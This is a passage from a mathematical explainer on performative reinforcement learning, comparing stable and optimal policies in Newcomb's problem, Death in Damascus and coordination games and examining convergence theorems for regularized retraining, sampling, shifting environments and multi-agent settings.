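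Mixing whole policies may help. In Mandal's version, the learner draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. Suppose the learner faces the predictor that switches at 0.5, and uses p = 0.5 in half the episodes and p = 0.499 in the other half. The money is in the blue box when p = 0.5 and in the red box when p = 0.499, so the learner averages $499.50. Any single policy would average $500 across those same two environments, so the mixture is within 50 cents of being stable. Mandal reports that in performative prediction such mixtures remove the need for any sensitivity assumption.

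In reinforcement learning, where the transitions can change too, Mandal proves that mixtures can always bring the local gap to zero, even when the environment's response is discontinuous. But he also constructs a chain of states where the global gap of every mixture stays above a positive constant. One end of the chain gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives no reward.

Even when a stable solution exists, it may be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for stability is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding one. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also among the hardest problems in this class.

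### How far apart stable and optimal policies can be

Even one-state problems show how much stable and optimal policies can differ. The values below are average rewards per step, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are ten times as large.

In Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p has the value V(p) = 5 + 5p. The only stable policy is to always take both boxes, and its value of 5 is the lowest of any policy. Always taking one box has a value of 10 and is the only optimal policy.

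In Death in Damascus, you must decide whether to stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in the city where he expects you to be. Bell and colleagues let Death choose each city with the same probability as your policy does, and assign 10 points to surviving. If you stay with probability p, then staying earns 10(1 − p) and fleeing earns 10p, so that

V(p) = p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

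The two actions earn the same only at p = 0.5, which is also where V(p) reaches its maximum of 5. The even mix is therefore both stable and optimal, while always staying and always fleeing are each worth 0. The optimal policy here has to be random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

The match also holds without symmetry between the cities. Bell and colleagues study a version in which you still get 5 points if Death finds you in Aleppo. If you flee with probability f, fleeing earns 10 − 5f and staying earns 10f. These are equal at f = 2/3, which also maximizes the performative value, 20f − 15f².

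The Coordination Game has two players who each choose *a* or *b*. Both get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. When the other player follows the same policy as the agent and chooses *a* with probability p, then *a* earns 2p, *b* earns 1 − p, and

V(p) = 2p² + (1 − p)²

Bell and colleagues list three strongly ratifiable policies: always *a* (value 2), always *b* (value 1), and *a* with probability 1/3 (value 2/3). Always choosing *a* is optimal. The mixed policy is the worst possible policy, because V(p) has its minimum at 1/3. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that a prediction problem can have several stable points, so stability alone may not determine what a learner gets.

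"Stable" here means that an agent exactly at a policy has no reason to move, not that the policy returns to its place after a small disturbance. The mix at p = 1/3 is stable only in this sense. At p = 0.34, *a* earns 0.68 and *b* earns 0.66, so the best response is to choose *a* every time. At p = 0.33, the best response is to choose *b* every time.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with a smaller gap. The policy plays action *a* with probability θ and *b* otherwise. Action *a* earns 1/2 − εθ and *b* earns 1/2 + εθ, for some positive ε below 1/4. Whenever θ is above zero, *b* is better, so the only stable policy is θ = 0, with a value of 1/2. But the performative value is

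V(θ) = θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²

This is largest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. If ε = 0.2, the stable policy has value 0.5 and the optimal policy has value 0.525. Playing *a* occasionally makes *b* more rewarding, and up to θ = 1/4 the extra reward from *b* outweighs the loss from playing *a*.

The optimal policy in this example is not even weakly ratifiable, because it plays both actions even though one earns more than the other. With ε = 0.2, *a* earns 0.45 and *b* earns 0.55. Bell and colleagues construct a more extreme case. If p is the probability of the first action, the second action earns −100(p − 1/2)² and the first always earns 1 more. Both rewards fall as the policy moves away from an even mix. The optimal policy has p = 0.505 and is worth about 0.50. The only strongly ratifiable policy always plays the first action and is worth −24.

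### Why the gap arises

In each of these problems, the policy picks the first of two actions with probability p. Let r₁(p) and r₂(p) be the expected rewards of the actions in the environment that this policy produces. The performative value is then V(p) = p r₁(p) + (1 − p) r₂(p), and its slope is

V′(p) = [r₁(p) − r₂(p)] + [p r₁′(p) + (1 − p) r₂′(p)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the action while the environment stays fixed. The second is the effect of the environment's reaction, averaged over the agent's actions. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box more often loses 5 through the action and gains 10 through the reaction, so the slope is 5. For the self-driving car with γ = 0.9, both effects are ten times as large: switching from giving way to pressing on loses 50 through the action and gains 100 through the reaction.

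If a stable policy plays both actions, the first bracket must be zero. At p = 0 the bracket may also be negative, and at p = 1 it may also be positive, because p can't move any further in the direction of improvement. An optimal policy satisfies the same conditions with the sum of the two brackets in place of the first bracket.

| Problem | Probability p refers to | Effect of the action | Effect of the reaction | Stable p | Optimal p |
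|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Taking one box | −5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Death in Damascus | Staying | 10 − 20p | 10 − 20p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coordination Game | Choosing *a* | 3p − 1 | 3p − 1 | 0, 1/3, 1 | 1 |
| Example of Mandal and colleagues | Choosing *a* | −2εp | ε(1 − 2p) | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last example, at p = 0, the effect of the action is zero, so the policy is stable. But the effect of the reaction is ε, so the agent would gain by playing *a* slightly more often. At p = 1/4, the two effects are −ε/2 and ε/2, which cancel.

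The two effects are equal in Death in Damascus and in the Coordination Game because the payoffs are symmetric. Choosing one action when the other side expects the second earns as much as choosing the second when the other side expects the first. At a stable policy that mixes, the effect of the action is zero, so the other effect is zero too and the policy is a flat point of the performative value. This point is a maximum in Death in Damascus and a minimum in the Coordination Game. Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry because taking one box when the predictor expects both earns 0, while taking both when it expects one earns 15.

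The same split holds with any number of states and actions. The slope of V^π_π is its slope in the upper π, with the environment fixed, plus its slope in the lower π, with the behaviour fixed. Stability restricts only the first slope. An optimal policy must be a stationary point of the performative value, meaning that no small change to it gives a first-order improvement. Chen and Huang note that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

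The two parts can also act in opposite directions on both sides of a stable point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a prediction problem in which the only stable model has the highest possible error. In a version with one parameter θ between −10 and 10, deploying the model produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and the learner tries to minimize the loss θ²/2 − θz. With z fixed, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so the only stable model is θ = 0, with a loss of 0. But the loss a model incurs after deployment is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is lowest at the two ends of the range, where it is −25.

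The slope of this loss at any θ is the sum of two parts: 0.25θ from changing the model and −0.75θ from the data's reaction. A learner that accounts only for the first part moves towards zero, although moving away from zero would lower the loss. If it starts at θ = 10 and repeatedly chooses the best model for the latest data, it goes to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and so on towards 0. Its loss after deployment rises from −25 to about −14.1 and then −7.9.

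## Why regularized retraining converges to a stable policy

In the prediction problem above, each round of retraining moved the model a quarter of the way to the stable point, but retraining does not always converge. In Death in Damascus, a learner that stays with probability 0.6 finds that fleeing earns more, so it switches to always fleeing. Death then waits in Aleppo, so the learner switches to always staying in the next round, and then back to always fleeing. It overshoots the stable policy, which is to stay or flee with equal probability, in every round, and every policy it deploys after the first earns nothing.

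Mandal and colleagues prevent such jumps by adding a penalty for concentrated behaviour. They prove that with a large enough penalty, retraining converges.

### One round of the loop

The learner starts each round with an occupancy measure d_t and goes through four steps.

1. It turns d_t into a policy π_t and deploys it.
2. The environment responds with transitions P_t and rewards r_t, which the learner observes.
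3. The learner finds the d ≥ 0 that maximises Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖², subject to the visit rule, which requires visits to match arrivals under P_t.
4. The solution becomes d_{t+1}.

The regularization term, (λ/2)‖d‖², favours spreading visits evenly, because the visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ) and the sum of squares for a fixed total is smallest when they are equal. It also makes the solution to step 3 unique and ensures that it changes gradually as the rewards change. Without the term, step 3 is a linear programme, whose solution can jump from one extreme to another when two rewards swap order.

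Step 3 also ignores the environment's reaction. The learner compares candidate values of d while holding the observed P_t and r_t fixed. If it used the P_d and r_d that each candidate would produce, and left out the penalty, the same maximisation would give the optimal policy.

In Newcomb's problem, a learner that has been taking one box observes a reward of 10 for one box and 15 for both, switches to taking both, and then earns 5. Taking both is still the better action, so the retraining loop stops. The learner never compares the 10 it used to earn with the 5 it earns now.

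If a round of retraining returns the occupancy measure it started with, the policy is, strictly speaking, stable only for the objective that includes the penalty. In Newcomb's problem with γ = 0.9, retraining converges to always taking both boxes for any regularization strength λ up to 0.5, but at λ = 1 it converges to a policy that takes one box a quarter of the time.

### How the penalty damps the swings

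In Death in Damascus with γ = 0.9, the penalised best response to a policy that stays with probability p is to stay with probability q, where

q − 1/2 = −(p − 1/2)/λ

and q is cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 2, each round halves the distance to the even mix and changes sides, so a learner that starts at 0.9 goes to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.525. With λ = 1 it alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 for ever. With a smaller λ the swings grow until the learner is again switching between always staying and always fleeing. The sensitivity ε_r in this problem is 1, measured against the occupancy measure, so retraining converges exactly when λ is greater than ε_r.

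Perdomo and colleagues had already proved a general result of this kind for prediction. They showed that retraining converges if ε < c/L. Here c is the minimum curvature of the loss, so the slope of the loss increases by at least c for each unit the model moves (strong convexity). L is the most that the slope at any given model can change per unit change in the data (smoothness), and ε is the most that the data can change per unit change in the deployed model.

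The proof compares retraining after deploying two different models, θ and θ′. The resulting data sets differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. At the best model for the first data set, the slope of the first loss is zero, so the slope of the second loss there is at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. Since the loss has curvature c, the best model for the second data set is at most (Lε/c)‖θ − θ′‖ away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most Lε/c. If Lε/c is below 1, this distance shrinks to zero over repeated rounds. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so retraining from any other model must converge to it.

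In the example with loss θ²/2 − θz and data z = 0.75θ, both c and L are 1 and ε is 0.75, which is why each round multiplied the distance by 0.75. In Death in Damascus, the penalty supplies the curvature, so c = λ, L = 1 and the factor is 1/λ. (The published theorem uses a single smoothness constant for changes in the data and in the model, but this step of the proof only needs the bound on changes in the data.)

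Low sensitivity alone does not guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best reply is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next best reply is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever for any ε > 0. This happens because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to limit how far the best reply moves. Expected return is also linear in the occupancy measure, so reinforcement learning without a penalty has the same lack of curvature.

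### A feasible set that moves

The penalty adds the missing curvature, but the proof still does not apply when the transitions change. Its comparison of slopes requires that the best model for one data set also be an available choice for the other. This is true for the bank, but for a reinforcement learner the transitions determine which occupancy measures are possible, so the best one under the old transitions may be impossible under the new ones.

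Suppose that from the second step on, other drivers cut in ahead of a car with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the car does at that moment. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to the state in which someone has cut in is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. If the car's new policy raises the probability to 0.6, this number rises to 5.4. No occupancy measure satisfies the visit rule in both environments, so the best solution for one cannot be used as a test point in the other.

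Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, a standard method in optimisation that replaces constraints with multipliers. Each state gets a multiplier h(s), which weights any violation of its visit rule. The multipliers can be any real numbers, so the set of choices is the same in every round. The transitions now affect only the function to be minimised, and the earlier proof can handle that kind of change.

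Given the best prices, the visits follow from

d(s, a) = [r_t(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P_t(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)] / λ

If we read h(s) as the value of being in state s, the bracket is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. State-action pairs with a larger bracket get more visits, and a larger λ reduces the differences. In Death in Damascus with p = 0.9 and λ = 2, the rewards are 1 for staying and 9 for fleeing, and the optimal h is −50. The formula gives 3 visits to staying and 7 to fleeing, which matches q = 0.3 above.

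The rest of the proof has three steps. First, the dual function has curvature of at least |A|(1 − γ)²/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. Second, a change in the rewards or transitions can change the dual function's slope only by a limited amount. This limit holds at the best prices, which is all the argument needs, because their norm is at most 3|S|/(1 − γ)², where |S| is the number of states. It doesn't hold for arbitrary prices, because the effect of a change in transitions grows with the size of h. Third, the formula for d turns a bound on how far the prices move into a bound on how far the visits move.

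The printed proof has a gap because it introduces Lagrange multipliers for the flow constraints but none for the requirement that visits cannot be negative. As a result, its formula can give negative visits. Suppose a process starts in a state it never leaves, and a second state has one action that stays there and another that leads to the first state. The process never reaches the second state, so that state should have no visits. With γ = 0.9, two actions in each state and no rewards, the formula gives the second state 3.18 visits with the action that stays and −0.32 with the action that leaves. The theorem may still be true, but a proof that covers such cases would need more multipliers, which might change the constants.

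### The threshold and the number of rounds

Theorem 1 of Mandal and colleagues requires

λ > 12|S|^1.5 (2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

Let μ be the right-hand side divided by λ. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable occupancy measure by at most μ, so the learner is within δ of it after 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − μ) rounds. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and λ at twice the threshold, this is 31 rounds. Reducing δ to 0.001 adds about nine more.

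The theorem needs only a modest number of rounds, but its threshold for λ can be far higher than necessary. In Death in Damascus there is one state, the transitions never change and ε_r = 1, so the theorem requires λ above 240,000, although any value above 1 is enough. Most of the difference comes from (1 − γ)⁴, which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.9. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that some penalty works than for choosing one. A penalty of 240,000 would outweigh the rewards in most problems and push the learner towards visiting all state-action pairs equally often.

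### Taking one step at a time

A company might prefer to adjust its policy a little after each deployment instead of computing a new one from scratch. In the gradient version of the loop, the learner moves d_t in the direction that improves the penalised objective fastest, with a step size η, and then takes the nearest occupancy measure that is possible under P_t:

d_{t+1} = Proj_t((1 − ηλ)d_t + ηr_t)

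Here Proj_t denotes the nearest point that satisfies the visit rule for P_t. Perdomo and colleagues also have a gradient version, but the set they project onto never changes.

Theorem 2 proves convergence for η = 1/λ under two conditions:

- λ ≥ max{4ε_r, 2|S|, 20γ²|S|^1.5 (ε_r + ε_p)/(1 − γ)²}
- ε_p < min{γ|S|/3, (1 − γ)⁴/(100γ³|S|)}.

When the step size η is 1/λ, the term with d_t vanishes and the learner picks the occupancy measure nearest to r_t/λ. Completing the square shows that this measure also maximises the penalised objective, so a single gradient step is the same as full retraining. Theorem 2 therefore in effect gives a second set of conditions under which repeated full retraining converges. The required λ grows with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, but there is also a limit on ε_p that no choice of λ can relax. With one state and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.0000014.

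Small gradient steps can converge where full retraining does not. In Death in Damascus, a gradient step multiplies the distance to the even mix by 1 − η(λ + 1). With λ = 0.5, full retraining ends up switching between always staying and always fleeing, while gradient steps with η = 0.5 take the learner from 0.9 to 0.6 and then 0.525. Small steps don't move the learner far enough to overshoot, so they converge here even with no penalty, a case the theorem does not cover.

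### Learning from samples

So far the learner has known P_t and r_t exactly, but in practice it has only the data its own policy generates. In performative prediction, deploying a model yields independent samples from the new distribution, which can be used to evaluate any other model on that distribution. But a reinforcement learner that has deployed π_t sees only the states π_t reaches and the actions π_t takes there. Finding the next policy from such data is an offline reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns from records of another policy's behaviour.

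The data must cover the state-action pairs that the new policy would visit. Mandal and colleagues assume that there is a number B such that, for every deployed policy, the penalised best response visits each state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. Pairs that the best response never visits can be missing from the data.

This assumption is demanding because it applies to every policy the learner could deploy. In Death in Damascus, a policy that always flees produces no data about staying. The best response to it would mostly stay, so no finite B is large enough. With λ = 2, the penalty keeps the probability of staying between 0.25 and 0.75 in every best response, so B = 2.5 is enough once the learner has deployed one.

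To use the data, the learner combines the objective and the visit rules into one function of d and h:

L(d, h) = Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖² + Σ_s h(s) × (starts in s + discounted arrivals in s − visits to s)

The learner looks for a saddle point, where d maximises the function and h minimises it. If d breaks a visit rule, some h can make the function arbitrarily low, so the maximising d must obey the rules. The learner can estimate the function from records of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. It weights each record by d(s, a)/d_t(s, a), so that pairs the new policy would visit more often count for more. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so B has to be limited.

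Theorem 3 doubles the threshold on λ and keeps the same form for the number of rounds. (Its printed μ is not divided by λ, presumably because of a misprint.) To come within δ of the stable occupancy measure with high probability, the learner needs a number of samples in each round proportional to |A|²B²/δ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving δ takes 16 times as much data. The contraction outweighs the sampling error until the learner is within δ, and after that the error is too small to push it back out.

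### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested the retraining loop on a grid where several agents jointly steer one actor to a goal. The learning agent, called the principal, proposes a direction. The other agents, called followers, can intervene, and if most of them do, the actor goes where they choose. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, most cells give −0.01 or −0.02, and hazardous cells give −0.5. A follower receives a penalty of 0.05 each time it intervenes. Each follower plans on its own copy of the grid, with some cells changed at random, so it may intervene when this doesn't help.

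The followers are the environment that responds to the deployed policy. After each deployment, the experimenters calculate how good each option looks to the followers, average these values, and apply a softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × value). β controls how sharply the followers react to differences in value. If one of two options is better by 0.02, the followers choose it 55% of the time at β = 10 and 98% of the time at β = 200.

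The main experiments used γ = 0.9 and 1,000 iterations. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200. With β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster. This pattern matches the theory, although the theory does not guarantee convergence at these values of λ. Other reported runs, with λ = 1 and β = 5, converged at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, Theorem 1 guarantees convergence with λ = 1 only if |S|^1.5 (2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p) is below about 0.000008.

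The gradient version converged for small step sizes and diverged for large ones. It converged fastest near η = 1/λ. In the sample-based version, the learner collected trajectories of up to 100 steps, and the experimenters repeated each run with 20 random seeds. With more trajectories, the learner converged to a smaller neighbourhood of the stable solution. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, solving for the saddle point worked better than estimating P_t and r_t and then solving the original problem.

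These experiments test whether repeated retraining converges. They mainly track the distance between successive occupancy measures, which can go to zero even at a policy with a poor performative value. They also use only one family of environments, with a response rule designed to be smooth.

### Environments that take time to adjust

The loop assumes that the environment has fully adjusted before the learner observes it, but users of a recommender may take weeks to learn how a new version behaves. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the transitions P_t and rewards r_t depend on the previous round's transitions and rewards as well as on the deployed policy. The constant ι limits the effect of the policy, and ε limits the effect of the previous environment. If ε is below 1 and the policy stays the same, the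 environment converges to a limit that does not depend on where it started. A policy is stable if it is a best response to its own limiting environment.

Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining. Ordinary retraining updates the policy every round. Delayed retraining, which they adapt from work on performative prediction, deploys the same policy for k rounds and then updates it using data from the last round only. Mixed delayed retraining, their own method, also updates after k rounds but uses data from all of them, taking more from the later rounds.

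Delayed retraining needs fewer updates than ordinary retraining. With ε = 0.9, γ = 0.9, 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.01, the formulas for a learner that knows the environment give 8 updates for delayed retraining and 164 for ordinary retraining. But at ε = 0.9, the influence of an old environment takes 44 rounds to fall below 1%, so waiting that long for each of the 8 updates would take about 350 rounds. Which method is better depends on whether computing a policy or deploying one takes more resources.

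The delayed version also has a weaker requirement on λ when the policy has little immediate effect. The bound for ordinary retraining is of order |S|^2.5/((1 − ε)(1 − γ)⁴), and delay multiplies it by ι. These conditions are only sufficient, though, and waiting can prevent convergence that would otherwise occur. Suppose Death's expectation moves only halfway towards the current policy in each round, and λ = 0.5. If Death expects the learner to stay with probability 0.7, a learner that updates every round chooses 0.1. The expectation moves to 0.4, the learner chooses 0.7, the expectation moves to 0.55, and both approach 0.5. A learner that waits for Death to adjust fully goes from 0.7 to 0.1, then alternates between 1 and 0. Death's slow reaction steadies the first learner as small gradient steps would, and waiting removes this effect.

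Mixing data from several rounds can help when ε is close to 1, because consecutive environments are then similar and older data is still informative. If v is the ratio of the amount of data from one round to the amount from the round before, mixing multiplies the number of samples needed per round by a factor that approaches (v − 1)/v for large k. The theorem requires v > 1/ε, so v can be closer to 1, and the saving larger, when the environment changes slowly.

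Rank and colleagues ran experiments on a two-agent version of the grid world, in which the second agent plays a weighted average of its previous policy and its new response. Mixed delayed retraining settled fastest with weights of 0.5 and 0.15 on the new response, although with k = 3 it updated its policy only once every three deployments. They attribute this to the larger amount of data behind each update. They measured the distance from each occupancy measure to the average of the last ten in the same run, so the result shows how fast each method settled, not how close it came to an independently computed stable policy.

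### Large state spaces and corrupted data

The bounds above grow quickly with the number of states, so they are useless for problems with millions of states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) extends retraining to environments whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of a set of features. Mandal notes that this extension still relies on sensitivity conditions.

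*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) shows that retraining can still approach a stable policy when a fraction ε of the data may be corrupted. The corruption adds an error of order √ε, so reducing it from 4% to 1% only halves this error.

Chen and Huang point out that earlier extensions of performative reinforcement learning all look for stable policies by retraining. The environment may respond slowly or the data may be corrupted, but the learner still treats the environment as fixed while it computes its next policy.

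### Retraining without a sensitivity limit

Mandal's later work gives up convergence to a single policy and so avoids the need for a penalty. The learner updates each state separately with Hedge, a standard method for making repeated choices when the payoffs can change arbitrarily:

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) exp(η w_t(s) Q_t(s, a))

Here Q_t(s, a) is the action value in the current environment and w_t(s) is the share of discounted visits that π_t makes to s. Actions with high values gain probability gradually. After T rounds, the learner outputs an equal mixture of the T policies. In Death in Damascus, the individual policies may keep shifting back and forth between the two cities, but these shifts cancel out in the mixture.

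With rewards between 0 and 1, the local stability gap of this mixture after T rounds is at most √(|S| ln|A|/(2T))/(1 − γ)², however abruptly the environment responds. With one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and about 3,500 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 1. Regularized retraining needs far fewer rounds when its conditions hold, because its error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

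The global gap also counts gains in states that the deployed policy seldom reaches. To bound it, Mandal has to assume that, for every policy, the next-state probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. They may vary freely within that distance, and the rewards may change arbitrarily. Hedge without the weights w_t(s) then reduces the global gap to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 900ε_P, which exceeds the highest possible value of 10, and is therefore uninformative, once ε_P is above about 0.011.

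Mandal describes a floor on the global gap of order γε_P/(1 − γ) as unavoidable for a learner that sees only its own trajectories. The theorem behind this claim covers only a learner that must discover which of K actions is special from at most K/(24ε_P²) trajectories. The special action does well while the policy gives it a probability below one half, and badly otherwise. A learner with enough data to identify this action could shrink the gap towards zero by alternating between policies that give it a probability just below one half and policies that give it exactly one half. A separate result holds for every mixture of policies and any amount of data, but its floor is proportional to ε_P², which is much smaller when ε_P is small.

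These methods still leave the environment's reaction out of the calculation. Mandal states that the rival policy used to measure stability "does not receive its own performative effect". Hedge therefore moves towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as the original loop does.

### Several learners at once

When several companies retrain their cars in the same traffic, each company's cars are part of the others' environment. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) studies a case in which such learners can still reach a stable outcome. In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes its policy. A player that improves its own value this way therefore also raises the potential, which is the same for all players. In the performative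 version, the potential function itself changes when the players change their policies.

Mandal bounds the global gap in this setting when each player takes small gradient steps and the output is a mixture of the joint policies from all rounds. With enough rounds, the gap falls to a level proportional to √(|S|n) ε_L, where n is the number of players and ε_L limits how much the potential changes per unit change in the joint policy. The bound also contains a factor similar to B, which is large if one player's change of policy would lead to states the players now rarely visit.

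Without a potential, the global gap can remain large even if the rules of the game never change. In Mandal's example, the first player must survive a chain of H stages, choosing between two actions at each. One action is safe, the other fails with probability 2ε, and the second player decides which is which. Suppose the first player chooses at random at every stage, while the second tosses a single coin to decide which action is safe at all stages.

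With ten stages and ε = 0.1, the first player survives each stage with probability 0.9, and the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Either action is equally likely to be safe, so changing its choice at a single stage would not help on average, and the local gap is zero. But if it chose the same action at every stage, its probability of surviving the chain would be 1 half the time and 0.8¹⁰ the other half, or about 55% on average.

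## What the regularizer costs, and when stable is close to optimal

The penalty that makes retraining converge also changes the policy it converges to. The effect is easiest to see in one-state problems with γ = 0, where the occupancy measure is the policy. Penalties in this setting are ten times as large as the equivalent ones for γ = 0.9.

### Two problems with a penalty

In Death in Damascus, each round of retraining now multiplies the distance from the even mix by −10/λ, so retraining converges only when λ is above 10. The penalty does not lower the stable policy's reward here, because the even mix is both the optimal policy and the policy with the smallest penalty.

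That is partly luck. In the version where you still get 5 points if Death finds you in Aleppo, the policy that is both stable and optimal flees with probability 2/3 and has a value of 6.67. Penalised retraining converges once λ exceeds 7.5, but to a policy that flees with probability (λ + 10)/(2λ + 15). At λ = 10 this probability is 0.57 and the policy's value is 6.53. At λ = 190, just above the threshold in Theorem 1 of Mandal and colleagues, the probability is 0.51 and the value is 6.28.

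In Newcomb's problem the penalised best response is to take one box with probability

q = 1/2 − 5/(2λ)

for λ of at least 5, and never to take one box for smaller λ. The predictor's expectation p does not appear, because it adds the same 10p to both actions. The learner therefore reaches the final policy in one round from any starting point, and would have done so without a penalty.

A learner that accounted for the predictor's response would maximise 5 + 5p minus the same penalty, which gives p = 1/2 + 5/(2λ). The table compares the values of the two policies, excluding the penalty from both values.

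| λ | Penalised stable policy: one-boxing | Value | Penalised optimal policy: one-boxing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 6.25 | 75% | 8.75 |
| 50 | 45% | 7.25 | 55% | 7.75 |
| 240 | 49% | 7.45 | 51% | 7.55 |

The sensitivity ε_r is 10, so Theorem 1 requires λ above 240. At that level the stable and optimal policies are almost the same, but only because the penalty pushes both close to an even mix of the two actions. The penalised stable policy beats always taking both boxes, which earns 5, but choosing by coin toss would earn 7.5 without any learning, and always taking one box would still earn 10.

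Guarantees about the optimum of a penalised objective therefore need careful interpretation. This includes Chen and Huang's guarantee, because their condition for reaching an optimal policy also requires a strong enough regularizer.

### Near-stability for the original rewards

Theorem 4 of Mandal and colleagues limits how far the penalised stable policy can be from stable once the penalty is removed. The argument is short. In the environment that the policy produces, no rival has a higher reward minus penalty. A rival can therefore have a higher reward only if it also has a larger penalty, and the gain can't exceed that penalty. Since visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), their squares add up to at most 1/(1 − γ)², so no rival gains more than

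λ/(2(1 − γ)²)

With λ at the threshold in Theorem 1, this becomes

6|S|^1.5 (2ε_r + 5|S|ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶

The error goes to zero as the sensitivities go to zero, because a less responsive environment requires a smaller penalty, which distorts the policy less.

For Newcomb's problem the bound is 120. The policy at λ = 240 takes one box 49% of the time and gives up 5 points whenever it does, so its actual shortfall is 2.45. No policy could have a shortfall above 5, which means that a bound of 120 gives no information. (The proofs assume rewards of at most 1, but dividing every payoff by 15 divides the penalty, the bound and the shortfall by 15 as well.)

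The bound is even weaker when later rewards matter. With one state, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and fixed transitions, no policy can be worth more than 10, so the bound is informative only if ε_r is below about 0.0000008. The rewards could then change by at most about 0.00001 between any two policies, so for most purposes the environment is an ordinary Markov decision process.

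### Near-optimality for the original rewards

Theorem 5 compares the penalised stable policy with the policy that is optimal without a penalty. Let ε be the larger of ε_r and ε_p. For some choice of λ, the difference in performative value is at most of order

max{ |S|^(5/3) |A|^(1/3) ε^(2/3)/(1 − γ)^(14/3), ε|S|/(1 − γ)⁴ }

The proof uses the penalised optimal policy as an intermediate step. The distance between the penalised stable and penalised optimal policies is at most proportional to ε/λ. In Newcomb's problem, their one-boxing probabilities differ by 5/λ. A larger λ brings these two policies closer together, but it can move both away from the true optimum.

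The proof therefore adds two errors, one proportional to ε²/λ² and one proportional to λ. Their sum is smallest when λ is proportional to ε^(2/3), which explains the unusual exponent. Making the environment eight times less responsive reduces this part of the bound only by a factor of four.

The published bound leaves out constants, so we can't evaluate it exactly for Newcomb's problem. But when γ = 0, the second error alone is λ/2, and the proof requires λ ≥ 4ε_r = 40. The bound is therefore at least 20, although the best and worst policies differ by only 5.

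The smallest λ that the proof allows is always below the threshold in Theorem 1 (40 against 240 in Newcomb's problem), so Theorem 1 may not guarantee that retraining reaches the policy that Theorem 5 describes. This problem disappears at very low sensitivity, because ε^(2/3) shrinks more slowly than ε and the chosen λ ends up above both limits. The claim that the error goes to zero as the sensitivity does therefore still holds.

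Mandal and colleagues expected that a more careful analysis would improve both bounds. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, do improve them considerably. Their method describes each state-action pair by a list of features, but it also covers the ordinary case, where every pair has a feature of its own. If only the rewards respond, their threshold in that case is

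λ > 25ε_r/8

whatever the discount factor or the number of states. For Newcomb's problem with γ = 0 this is 31.25 instead of 240, and the learner takes one box 42% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall from stability drops from 12 million to about 156. The largest possible shortfall is 50, so even the better bound is uninformative here.

Also, when the sensitivity is low, their bound on the distance from optimal is proportional to the sensitivity rather than to its 2/3 power.

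### A response that no penalty can damp

The second condition in Mandal and Radanović's theorem limits how strongly the transitions may respond to the deployed policy, however large λ is. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a separate feature for every pair, ε_p must be below about 0.0018. A small example contradicts Theorem 1 of Mandal and colleagues, which has no such limit and so implies that a large enough penalty makes retraining converge at any finite sensitivity.

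A car starts in a town centre, where it can turn left or right. One turn takes it to a ring road that it never leaves, and the other brings it back to the centre. There are no rewards. Which turn leads out depends on the car's policy. If the car turns left at least 80% of the time, left is the exit, and if it turns left at most 20% of the time, right is the exit. In between, the probability that a left turn leads out rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the car turns left more often, and a right turn leads out with the remaining probability. This dependence on the policy satisfies the sensitivity condition.

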